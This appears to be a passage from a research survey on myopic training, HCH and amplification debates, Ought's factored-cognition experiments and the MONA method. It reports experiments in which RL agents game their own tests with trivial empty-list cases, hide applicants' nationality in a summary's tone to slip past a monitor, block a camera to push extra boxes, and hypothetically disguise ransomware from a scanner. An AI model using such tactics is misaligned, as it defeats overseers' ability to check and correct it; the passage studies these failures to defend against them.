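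The model might also do better on later questions if it added a request for more computers to the flood plan. HCH wouldn't have included the request, so adding it would make the present answer a worse copy of HCH's, and a myopic model leaves it out. Hubinger cited a proof by Turner that the usual incentive to gather resources disappears when an agent's objective concerns its own actions and observations instead of the state of the world. Yudkowsky did not see why this would stop an agent from seeking computing power. Hubinger agreed that such an objective was not quite enough, since the agent might still cooperate with copies of itself or create far-sighted agents. He offered LCDT as evidence that these problems could be solved.

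Some critics thought he wanted to assemble many short-sighted reasoners into a far-sighted one. He replied that there was only one model, and that the recursion, in which people consult people, was in the target it imitates. He suggested replacing "imitate HCH" with "imitate Evan", because getting myopia to work poses the same problems in both cases.

This answers the claim that a myopic model can't produce a far-sighted plan, but it makes safety depend on what the model imitates. One commenter argued that if the imitated process would deceive people, a good imitation will deceive them too. The commenter added that an imitation too crude to copy the deception is probably also too crude to copy the planning that made the process worth imitating, because both come from reasoning about consequences. Hubinger said the first point was obviously true, and that the solution was to imitate something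 that wouldn't deceive anyone.

The commenter then asked what myopia adds if the target is already safe. Byrnes suggested that myopia is meant to prevent new dangers from arising as developers go from HCH, an ideal that nobody can run, to a trained network.

Another participant proposed leaving the long-range thinking to people. A program could search for the arrangement of 100 atoms, in a box one nanometre wide, that transfers torque most efficiently. It could run similar searches for tiny logic gates, which engineers could then use to copy an existing microprocessor design. This is consistent with the conservation law because the engineers supply the foresight. The proposal works only if people can do the long-range thinking themselves, which HCH also assumes.

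A commenter predicted Yudkowsky would reply to Hubinger that the far-sightedness has moved into HCH, which is now either the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that isn't capable enough. Danger and lack of capability are separate objections, and whether a trained model would match HCH is another question.

### Whether a tree of short tasks is capable enough

Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but suspected that it could not do work on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind. He suggested giving the myopic model a more powerful objective, which is to output the hypothesis h with the highest value of

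(HCH's prior probability for h) × (probability of the data if h is true)

Suppose HCH gives one hypothesis a prior of 0.5 and another 0.02, but the data have a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.3 under the second. Multiplying the two numbers for each hypothesis gives 0.0005 and 0.006, so the model outputs the second. HCH only has to judge how plausible a hypothesis is, and the model can find hypotheses that no person in the tree would have thought of.

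Hubinger believed this would be safe for a myopic optimiser but not for a far-sighted one. However, the model now searches for the output with the highest score, as it does in approval-based amplification. He had worried that the search there would exploit human mistakes. If HCH gives too high a prior to some strange hypothesis, the search may find it. The commenter who had posed the dilemma said Hubinger's proposals only pushed the problem back a step, like adding gears to a perpetual motion machine.

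In a 2018 critique, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky questioned whether Christiano's approach would be capable enough. He imagined agents that each run for at most a day, starting out with arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a group of them could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design. He thought the agents could succeed only by mechanically operating some larger program that none of them understood.

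He also contrasted amplification with AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for it. AlphaGo's training has an outside standard, because the rules of Go determine who won. Suppose instead that a network picks somewhat better moves the longer it runs, and developers train a second network to predict the result of a long run directly. If the first network's moves stop improving after a while, repeating the procedure can't make them better, and nothing in the procedure shows whether the moves are any good. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

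Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which they disagreed and running experiments. Good evidence would be accuracy that keeps rising as the tree gets deeper, on questions that no single worker could answer, while each worker sees only a small piece. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was already looking for such evidence. It used the term *factored cognition* for splitting mental work into small pieces that people can do without knowing the overall task.

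### What people managed in small pieces

In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. An app gave each person one subquestion at a time, usually with 90 seconds to work on it.

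The group took at least one to two hours to answer a question that takes one person five to ten minutes. Participants finished only a few questions, partly because each session lasted an hour. The update describes factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that the group could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice, but thought the experiments had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

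The extra time that splitting takes matters less for amplification, because M learns to give the final answer directly. Most of that time goes into producing training data, though someone still has to finish enough trees to train M.

Ought also ran a relay in which each person worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then passed their notes to the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and those who took part made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence against splitting up work, since 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, or at most about 40 minutes of work each. The relay also differed from HCH because players could see what earlier players had written.

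In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that tasks of any interesting complexity needed extremely large trees, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. It also mentions that imitation has a problem when a model can't copy people exactly, because a demonstration of a good answer doesn't show which imperfect answers are better than others. Ought's later experiments are therefore closer to debate and approval-based amplification than to the imitation that Hubinger preferred.

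The new experiments worked like this:

1. A judge has to decide what the writer of an album review thinks of the album, but can read at most 650 characters, which is less than the whole review.
2. Two experts who have read the review propose different answers. One is honest and the other tries to trick the judge, though neither can lie about quotations.
3. The judge can ask up to six questions.
4. Both experts answer each question, and a new judge decides which answer is honest by the same procedure, until some judge decides without asking anything further.

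Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants did not develop good general strategies just by playing, and one careless mistake could let the malicious expert win. The trees still became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without deciding the original question.

The most detailed results come from a simpler experiment by Ought (2020), in which experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made claims about them that were clearly true or clearly false. For each claim, its author wrote an argument supporting it with quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut the argument. Judges saw each step without the others, though many judges rated several steps of the same argument. At least four people rated every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

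The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The table shows the best results for each depth when at least 80% of accepted claims had to be true.

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim split into subclaims with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

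Calling every claim false would have been right about 51% of the time, so the arguments did help the judges somewhat. But Ought chose the pass marks for each row after seeing the data, and for the deepest arguments, three settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The last two rows also don't differ significantly, and some judges of the deeper arguments saw slightly more text. Ought concluded that the method could identify some bad arguments but was brittle even when the arguments had only a few steps.

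If every step must pass, longer sound arguments are more likely to be rejected. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, a sound argument with five steps passes 59% of the time, and one with 100 steps passes about 0.003% of the time. Having several people check each step can reduce these errors, but people in the experiment often disagreed widely about the same step.

In its 2019 work, Ought also used GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions that required several facts, search for each fact and combine the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model's way of splitting the problem matched a person's 15% of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that models could learn to split up questions. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores are a poor guide to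 what is possible now. Ought didn't test whether splitting the work made the result safer.

### Whether harmless steps add up to a harmless whole

Yudkowsky's main argument in 2018 was that a system made of well-meaning parts isn't necessarily safe. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese, without understanding the conversation. Yudkowsky added that if the system orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the food they want.

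Yudkowsky asked what a large group of agents would look like in practice, and Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Even if its members could refuse a step, they couldn't tell whether the result would be used for good or evil unless they understood what they were producing.

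Suppose one worker in a tree makes small changes to a message, a second picks whichever version they find most convincing, and a third sends that version back for another round. None of them does anything harmful, but after thousands of rounds the message may be very convincing whether or not it is true. Yudkowsky gave a similar example of a group of people with an IQ of 90 who unknowingly run a search for whatever wins their approval. He expected that if the search produced something much smarter than they are, it would manipulate them.

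In the replies published by MIRI, Christiano denied arguing that good parts make a good whole. He said that systems go wrong because specific *optimisation pressures* in them select for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that are free of these pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such pressures, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification would then face its original problem again.

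This reply is more convincing about what would make a tree safe than about whether such a tree could do the work. If the tree's members refused to run any search they don't understand, the message in the example would never go through its thousands of rounds. But if inventing something like Hessian-free optimisation requires that kind of search, a tree that refuses to run it won't be capable enough. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed here about how far people can break mental work into pieces. Demski's test also suggests that independent mistakes in the tree would matter less than one that spreads through it.

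The film reviews provide a small example of plausible steps that lead to a false conclusion. One reviewer was glad that a film's artistic view of history was spreading, but an argument claimed the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. This seemed to follow from the subclaims that the film was political, that it criticised Chinese Communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. The second expert couldn't point out the error because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

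In the settings Ought used to study mistakes, judges accepted nine of the 25 false claims, overlooking missing evidence in eight of them. The second expert had read the whole review and could have noticed the problem, so allowing rebuttals in ordinary sentences might help. The obfuscated arguments found in debate are harder to deal with because neither debater can find the flaw.

These experiments tested for false claims about short texts, not for harmful plans that emerge from a large group. In a better test of safety, a tree of workers would do a task whose result an outsider can inspect in full, such as writing a long computer program. Some workers would secretly try to insert a harmful feature while making every step look reasonable. Researchers could then measure how often the other workers notice, and whether they notice more or less often in larger trees. They should also run the test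 without saboteurs, since Yudkowsky's concern is that a harmful search can arise even when everyone means well.

### How closely a trained model has to match

Even if HCH were capable and safe, developers would use a trained copy of it. A commenter on evhub's post compared this to copying a trustworthy person called Bob and running the copy a million times faster, so that in one year it could do a million years of thinking about how to keep advanced AI safe. If the copy were exact, people would have as much reason to trust it as to trust Bob.

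Yudkowsky replied that nobody would have such an exact copy until long after other AI systems had ended the world. Earlier copies would be imperfect, and he expected them to kill people if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. He added that even a faithful copy would eventually break under sufficiently complicated uses, because the real Bob would too, but he thought HCH would fail long before that.

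Hubinger accepted that imperfect copies are an objection to ordinary imitative amplification, because a model trained only to behave like Bob would probably have some other aim that happened to produce similar behaviour. Ngo asked why a model trained to copy HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger answered that he did not plan to train on imitation alone, and that developers would have to check what kind of agent they were getting.

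Ngo then asked why myopia would be more natural for a model to learn than obeying humans. Hubinger said researchers already know how to build myopic optimisers if they don't need to be competitive, but don't know how to build an obedient one at any level of ability. Ngo asked which myopic optimisers Hubinger meant, but got no answer.

Yudkowsky explained in 2018 why it matters that an AI copies a human exactly. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as secretly making the computer's memory send out phone signals. If an AI copies a human programmer exactly, its program contains hidden features only if the programmer would have included them. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in amplification. An inexact copy may lose this advantage, depending on what kind of errors it makes.

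| How the copy differs from the person | Yudkowsky's view of the protection against hidden features |
|---|---|
| Its outputs are close by a simple numerical measure | Lost quickly if a clever system chooses the errors |
| It behaves exactly like the person with an IQ five points lower | Still fairly good |
| Human testers can't tell it from a person | None against anything the testers can't detect |

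He also argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program whose play scholars couldn't distinguish from that of the Japanese master Shūsaku would be harder to build than one that could beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Developers might therefore need a very powerful AI to make the copy, and they would have to make that AI safe before amplification could help.

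Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible but said he didn't rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer that could see enough of a weaker agent's thinking to recognise harmful side effects, along with methods for finding situations where the agent was likely to fail. A copy could then be much less capable than the original without becoming dangerous. He thought both problems were hard, and said he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either was impossible to solve.

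Researchers could test how closely M copies Amp(M) by running Amp(M) in full on questions small enough to allow it and comparing the answers. They would need to look at which questions M answers differently, as well as how many. Suppose M agrees with Amp(M) on 99% of 10,000 questions, which leaves 100 where they differ. If those 100 are scattered at random, M is probably just a slightly worse adviser. If most of them are about how much access to give AI systems, M may have an aim that Amp(M) doesn't share, even though the agreement rate is the same.

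## The revised requirement: short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Hubinger's version of myopia concerns a model's internal reasoning, so checking it would require interpretability tools that can reveal that reasoning. A later version restricts only training. The model may plan any distance ahead, but training must never reinforce a step because of what happened after it. Developers can check this by reading their own code, as they can with a discount factor of zero. Because training ignores what actually happens later, the overseer's rating of each step includes a forecast of its long-run effects.

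### Supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) describes a similar choice. An outcome-based system learns from final results, whereas in a process-based system, people split the work into steps they can understand and supervise the reasoning at each one. For example, an outcome-based system that advises a business would train on eventual returns and learn to choose actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would imitate actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor who has assessed them thoroughly with the help of AI tools.

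Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. In the short term, it makes AI useful for work such as policy decisions and long-range forecasting, where developers have no outcomes to train on. In the long term, it avoids catastrophes that could result from systems gaming their outcome measures. Ought said the post contained almost no new ideas, and credited any new ones mainly to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, first author on the decoupled approval paper.

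Byrnes examined the proposal in 2023, in an essay now titled *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He concentrated on a version by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which works like this:

1. The AI thinks, perhaps for hours, with no access to people or the live internet.
2. It proposes one outside action, such as sending a particular email.
3. In a small fraction of cases, an auditor rates the proposal before anyone carries it out.
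4. Training uses the rating to adjust only what the AI did since its previous proposal.

"Process-based" is a slightly misleading name for this version, because the process is the sequence of proposals, and the auditor doesn't need to understand the hours of hidden thinking behind each one.

Byrnes agrees that the procedure solves one problem with ordinary training. An AI might do something slightly manipulative that nobody notices, do better at its task because of it, and earn a higher reward. Over time, training could make the AI more manipulative and better at hiding it. Under this procedure, each rating adjusts only the thinking that led to one proposal. The AI can't act on the outside world while it thinks, so training can't reinforce manipulation of this kind. Training can still teach the AI to make proposals look better than they are, which Byrnes considers much less dangerous.

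Byrnes doesn't think the procedure prevents a model from acquiring long-term aims. The auditor's expectations about the future affect the rating, so the AI has to form expectations about the future to predict it. The futures it expects will therefore tend to coincide with high ratings, and it may come to want some of them. Training strengthens such a desire as long as it improves the next proposal. Byrnes worries about a capable AI reaching a situation unlike its training, where acting on the desire no longer earns a good rating and a correction may come too late.

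### The objective

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", turns this kind of supervision into a training objective. Write R(s, a) for the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) maximises the average of the same discounted sum as before, which in this notation is

R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + …

where each state depends on earlier actions. MONA chooses the first action to maximise

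R(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁)

and treats every later action the same way. A is the *non-myopic approval*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

The business-plan example shows what A adds. Suppose the system can also respond to the flawed plan with pleasant small talk. The overseer enjoys the small talk slightly more than hearing about the flaw, but it does little to improve the plan. The numbers are again invented.

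| First reply | Reward now | Reward at step 2 | Overseer's forecast | Ordinary RL, γ = 1 | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Small talk | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flattery | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ordinary RL favours flattery. Setting γ to zero without adding approval favours small talk, which has the highest immediate reward. MONA favours the honest answer because the overseer can see that finding the flaw will help later. When optimising step 1, MONA does not count the 1.0 that flattery would earn at step 2.

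If that later reward were credited to earlier actions, training would reinforce any early action that had raised it, whether by improving the plan or by misleading the person rating it. This would happen even if the overseer didn't understand or notice how the action raised the reward. Under MONA, an early action gets credit for a distant benefit only if the overseer expected that benefit.

The training procedure changes only slightly. Developers let the agent work through the whole task, split the record into single steps and add the approval to each step's reward. They then apply the usual update as if each step were a complete episode.

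Step-level rewards alone do not make optimisation short-sighted. Developers who use process supervision often reward each step but still let training add up the rewards over the episode. This reinforces steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, no matter how they do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave step-level rewards to the ordinary RL agents in their experiments too.

*Reward hacking* is when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent must take at least two steps to get the high return. MONA is aimed at this kind.

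The MONA paper's main theorem is about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. An ordinary RL agent's action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. For a MONA agent, the chain of causes ends with the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by setting up a higher rating at a later one.

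### Tests that the agent writes for itself

The first case study represents work that people can't fully evaluate without relying on the agent. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, is given a programming problem described in words. At step 1 it writes ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. At step 2 it writes a program, and its reward depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes.

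Another copy of Gemini rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. For example, one problem is to write a function that removes consecutive duplicates from a list. The ordinary RL agent wrote repeated tests with an empty list as input, for which the correct output is an empty list. It then wrote a program that always returns an empty list, which passes every test.

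The actual reward weights the tests a tenth as much as the program and subtracts 0.002 per character of code. Suppose both sets of tests earn 0.1. A real solution of 200 characters passes 90% of the varied tests, and the fake one is 35 characters long.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for the tests, ordinary RL | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
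| Empty lists only | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.07 = 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.1 |

MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer the empty-list tests, though in this example it gives no reason to prefer varied tests either. Coverage was deliberately left out of the approval in the experiment, so the approval only partly predicted which tests would be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues built a set of 1,149 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. The ordinary RL agents earned a higher reward on their own tests than the MONA agents did, but they wrote worse programs, which did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them.

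The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini was already good at such problems, so without this instruction training would have had little to improve. Farquhar and colleagues believe that the prompt subtly affected what the agents tried. In early versions of the task, the model rarely attempted to hack, and both methods produced safe agents. The experiment therefore shows how each method treats a hack once the agent tries it, but gives little evidence of how often a normal model would try.

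### Loan decisions with a hidden message

In the second case study, the agent first summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that the rewarded decision always matches the applicant's nationality, but only 70% of the time matches whether their income exceeds their expenses.

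A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that relies on income and expenses can therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while one that knows the nationality can average 1. The researchers wanted the agent to accept the lower score, because using nationality is unfair.

Ordinary RL agents exceeded the limit, so the summaries must have carried information about nationality. Yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the agents had learned to express nationality through tone. In one case, the rewarded decision was to accept a teacher if she was Welsh and reject her if she was English. She earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which left $355. When the application called her Welsh, the summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary included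 a warning that she had very little disposable income.

To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed it in the applications while keeping the original correct answers. The ordinary RL agents then did much worse, while the MONA agents did about as well as before. The MONA agents' original score was also roughly the best possible without using nationality. The researchers ran each method five times.

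The hack needs two steps because a biased summary leads to no reward until the agent uses it to make a decision. Under MONA, training adjusts the summary only in response to the monitor's penalty, so the agent gets no reward for passing on the hidden information.

The experiment is good evidence that long-horizon training can lead ordinary RL agents to produce hidden messages, but weak evidence that pressure from a monitor causes them to. The team later found that in one run it had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and *rewarded* the agent for mentioning nationality, yet the result was almost identical. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it learned to convey it through tone more easily than to state it openly.

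### Blocking a camera

The first two tasks have only two steps, so the third uses a simulated 4×4 grid to study longer hacks. An agent can push two boxes around the grid, which has a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for most other moves, with a limit of 50 moves per episode. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in.

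The intended solution earns 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 if it takes 8 moves, and the hack earns 2 − 0.23 = 1.77 if it takes 25. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore block the camera.

To generate approval, Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy for pushing exactly one box into the hole, then calculated how much reward an agent following that policy would still earn from each position. A position five moves from the goal is worth about 0.95, and a position nine moves away is worth about 0.91. Pushing a box towards the camera usually makes the intended solution take longer, so it gets less approval than heading for the hole.

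They also varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps of reward it considered. At one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. The hack became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random noise to the approval to imitate a less accurate overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed strongly without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

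In a modified version with four boxes, blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The longer the hack took to set up, the further ahead the agent could look without finding it. A developer can't use this to choose a safe horizon exactly, because that would require knowing in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

These agents used an exact planning method, so Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks. The ordinary RL networks learned to hack in two of three runs, and the MONA networks learned the intended behaviour. The researchers also started MONA training from a network that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a fresh network needed to learn the right behaviour. This rules out the explanation that MONA works only because its agents never come across the hack.

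The designers calculated the approval from the ideal policy, which they already knew. The grid therefore shows what happens when somebody can supply good forecasts, but not whether people can supply them for difficult work.

### Approval that depends on what happened

MONA requires the overseer to forecast an action's effects without observing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested removing this rule in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary.

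The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it could still influence the frozen copy. It learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. Multi-step reward hacking returned even though each update optimised only one step.

The paper ranks possible sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

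| How the overseer judges an action | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task themselves | Approves only of plans they could carry out |
| Estimates how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Must be able to see why the action helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
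| Finishes the task themselves in an accurate simulator or for real, then looks at the reward | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real and copies the calculation that ordinary RL would make | Same as ordinary RL |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. The third method shows how an overseer can break the rule without realising it. If traders in a prediction market noticed the biased tone of a loan summary, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the reward would be high.

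The paper leaves the question of which methods best balance safety and creativity to future work. The independent researcher Nathan Heath studies this question in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the public version of the grid task and approval that a model has learned. A toy grid is a reasonable place to start, but a good forecast will be harder to distinguish from a leaked outcome in open-ended work. A human overseer who has watched similar agents for months has also learned from outcomes, though not from the outcome of the action being judged.

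### Hacks that a short horizon doesn't stop

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program at step 2 that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer, which would earn a high reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones, but this depends on keeping steps small. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. This could be very restrictive for a highly capable agent, though they are uncertain how restrictive.

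MONA also can't guarantee that an agent avoids every multi-step hack. The paper gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two paths at the start and then has no further choices.

| Path | Rewards in order | Total after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Down | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead goes up, one that looks two steps ahead goes down, and one that looks three steps ahead goes up. If the final 100 came from a hack, the most short-sighted agent would reach it because the first step happened to give a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of accident much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, and think long hacks that look good from the first step are rare. They could not prove this without strong assumptions about the environment.

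An agent may also have aims of its own. If developers succeed in giving a model a particular character, the model may pursue hacks that training never rewarded. MONA removes one reason training might create such behaviour, but the checks Hubinger wanted would still have to come from elsewhere.

### Compared with Arthur and Hugh

Farquhar and colleagues formalise and test an idea that they say is similar to the one behind Christiano's approval-directed agents. In both, the agent optimises for the short term while the overseer's approval takes the long term into account, but the designs differ in several ways.

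| Point | Approval-directed agent | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | Arthur predicts Hugh's rating of each option and takes the best | Training makes highly rated actions more likely |
| Reward from the environment | None | Counts for the present step |
| Hindsight | The imagined Hugh may have it | The overseer must not observe the action's results |
| Protecting the overseer | Hugh rates the action as if asked instead of Arthur taking it | Later steps can't benefit earlier ones, but one step can still mislead |
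| Helping the overseer | Hugh consults copies of Arthur | Developers add a separate method of oversight |

The biggest change is the treatment of hindsight. Christiano allowed it because he wanted the best available judgement of an action. The loan experiment with the frozen copy shows why hindsight is risky when a learning system produces the results the overseer looks at.

The immediate reward matters too, because it lets MONA improve on an expert, at least in theory. Suppose the approval for an action equals what an expert would go on to earn if they took over afterwards. The agent can then choose the best action for the expert to continue from, even if the expert would have chosen another. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent doing this in every state earns at least as much as the expert. A perfect imitator, such as the one Hubinger wanted, would earn exactly as much as the expert.

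MONA is close to the common practice of training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies, which is also short-sighted optimisation of human approval. But MONA can also combine the ratings with a reward from the environment, and developers can extend its horizon by a fixed number of steps. With a horizon of *M* steps, the agent counts rewards up to *M* steps ahead and relies on approval for anything later.

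### Ngo's objections revisited

Ngo discussed failures of myopia with the MONA team, who accept several of his points in their paper. He had argued that a discount rate of zero doesn't rule out any behaviour, because approval can teach an agent everything that a far-sighted reward would. A theorem in the paper supports him by showing that if approval equals the future reward an optimal agent would earn, a MONA agent behaves optimally for the original reward. The team presents this as proof that short-sighted training can perform well, but it also means that such an agent will exploit any flaw in the original reward that an optimal agent would exploit. MONA's answer to Ngo is therefore its rule about where approval comes from, and the short horizon is useful only with that rule.

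The experiment with the frozen copy is also relevant to Shah's suggestion that overseers could wait to see the results before rating each step. Ngo had warned that this might reward manipulation again. The MONA paper, on which Shah is a senior author, advises against waiting for the results.

Ngo's novel, in which propaganda reaches the overseer through a forecast, is a harder case. Under the second method in the ranking, the overseer would judge each paragraph without seeing what the system writes next, so later propaganda could not reach them. But they also couldn't reward an opening whose value depends on details they haven't thought of. Ngo had described this trade-off, and MONA accepts the loss of performance in exchange for safety.

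It accepts his main complaint about capability in the same way. When AlphaGo played move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first took it for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer giving approval would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to get from MONA. They point out that Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is good. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and people may not be able to tell which.

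### How much capability the overseer costs

Byrnes thinks the loss could be far greater than a few missed brilliant moves. For highly capable AI he calls it potentially infinite, meaning a system trained this way might achieve nothing significant. He compares the AI to an employee who believes the world will end just before each email goes out, and that the boss will then judge only whether sending it looked like a good idea. This employee cares only about that judgement, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting.

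His first difficulty is that the auditor lacks context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This could be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Because the AI is looking for the proposal with the highest rating, the auditor also has to be able to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar. Byrnes suspects that the auditor would have to redo much of the project to do this.

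The second difficulty arises when an AI needs to learn something. It might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't see whether the AI is unsure, and training rewards the AI for whatever explanation sounds best. The AI therefore learns to ask for information that an auditor would expect it to need, which may differ from what it needs.

Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer. People can usually evaluate a plan more easily than they can make one. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it, though this gives it another chance to mislead. Approval can be slow and expensive during training. The overseer might spend days on one action or commission research on it, provided nobody uses the action's result. MONA also gives the agent the immediate reward for each step, which Karnofsky's auditors don't use.

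The experiments can't settle this disagreement. Summarising a loan application doesn't require knowledge of a long project, and in the grid the approval came from a complete solution. A test of Byrnes's objection would need a task with hundreds of dependent steps and overseers who don't know how to finish it. Byrnes warns that his view assumes future AI will learn more like a human brain than like today's language models, and that his complaints may have good answers.

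### Adding debate to each step

Because MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Debate is one such method. An agent could propose a step, two debaters could argue about whether it is wise, and the judge's verdict could serve as the approval.

The two kinds of horizon discussed earlier would then apply to different systems. The acting agent would receive one rating for one step, while the debaters would still need credit for the whole exchange. The judge would have to rule before anyone saw the action's effects.

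Debaters might also handle the loan summary better than a prediction market. A trader who notices the hidden message profits by predicting a high reward and has no reason to explain it, whereas a debater arguing against the summary could win by pointing the message out. The approach would still have debate's problems, including obfuscated arguments.

### Long-horizon training in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They judged that developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised improving monitoring first. They wanted to study the method early because they expected monitoring to become insufficient as agents improved.

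To explain why, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money through a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A basic scanner catches the malicious code. If developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, it may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer had never thought about compression. They compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist an antibiotic, and say MONA may already be worth using where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

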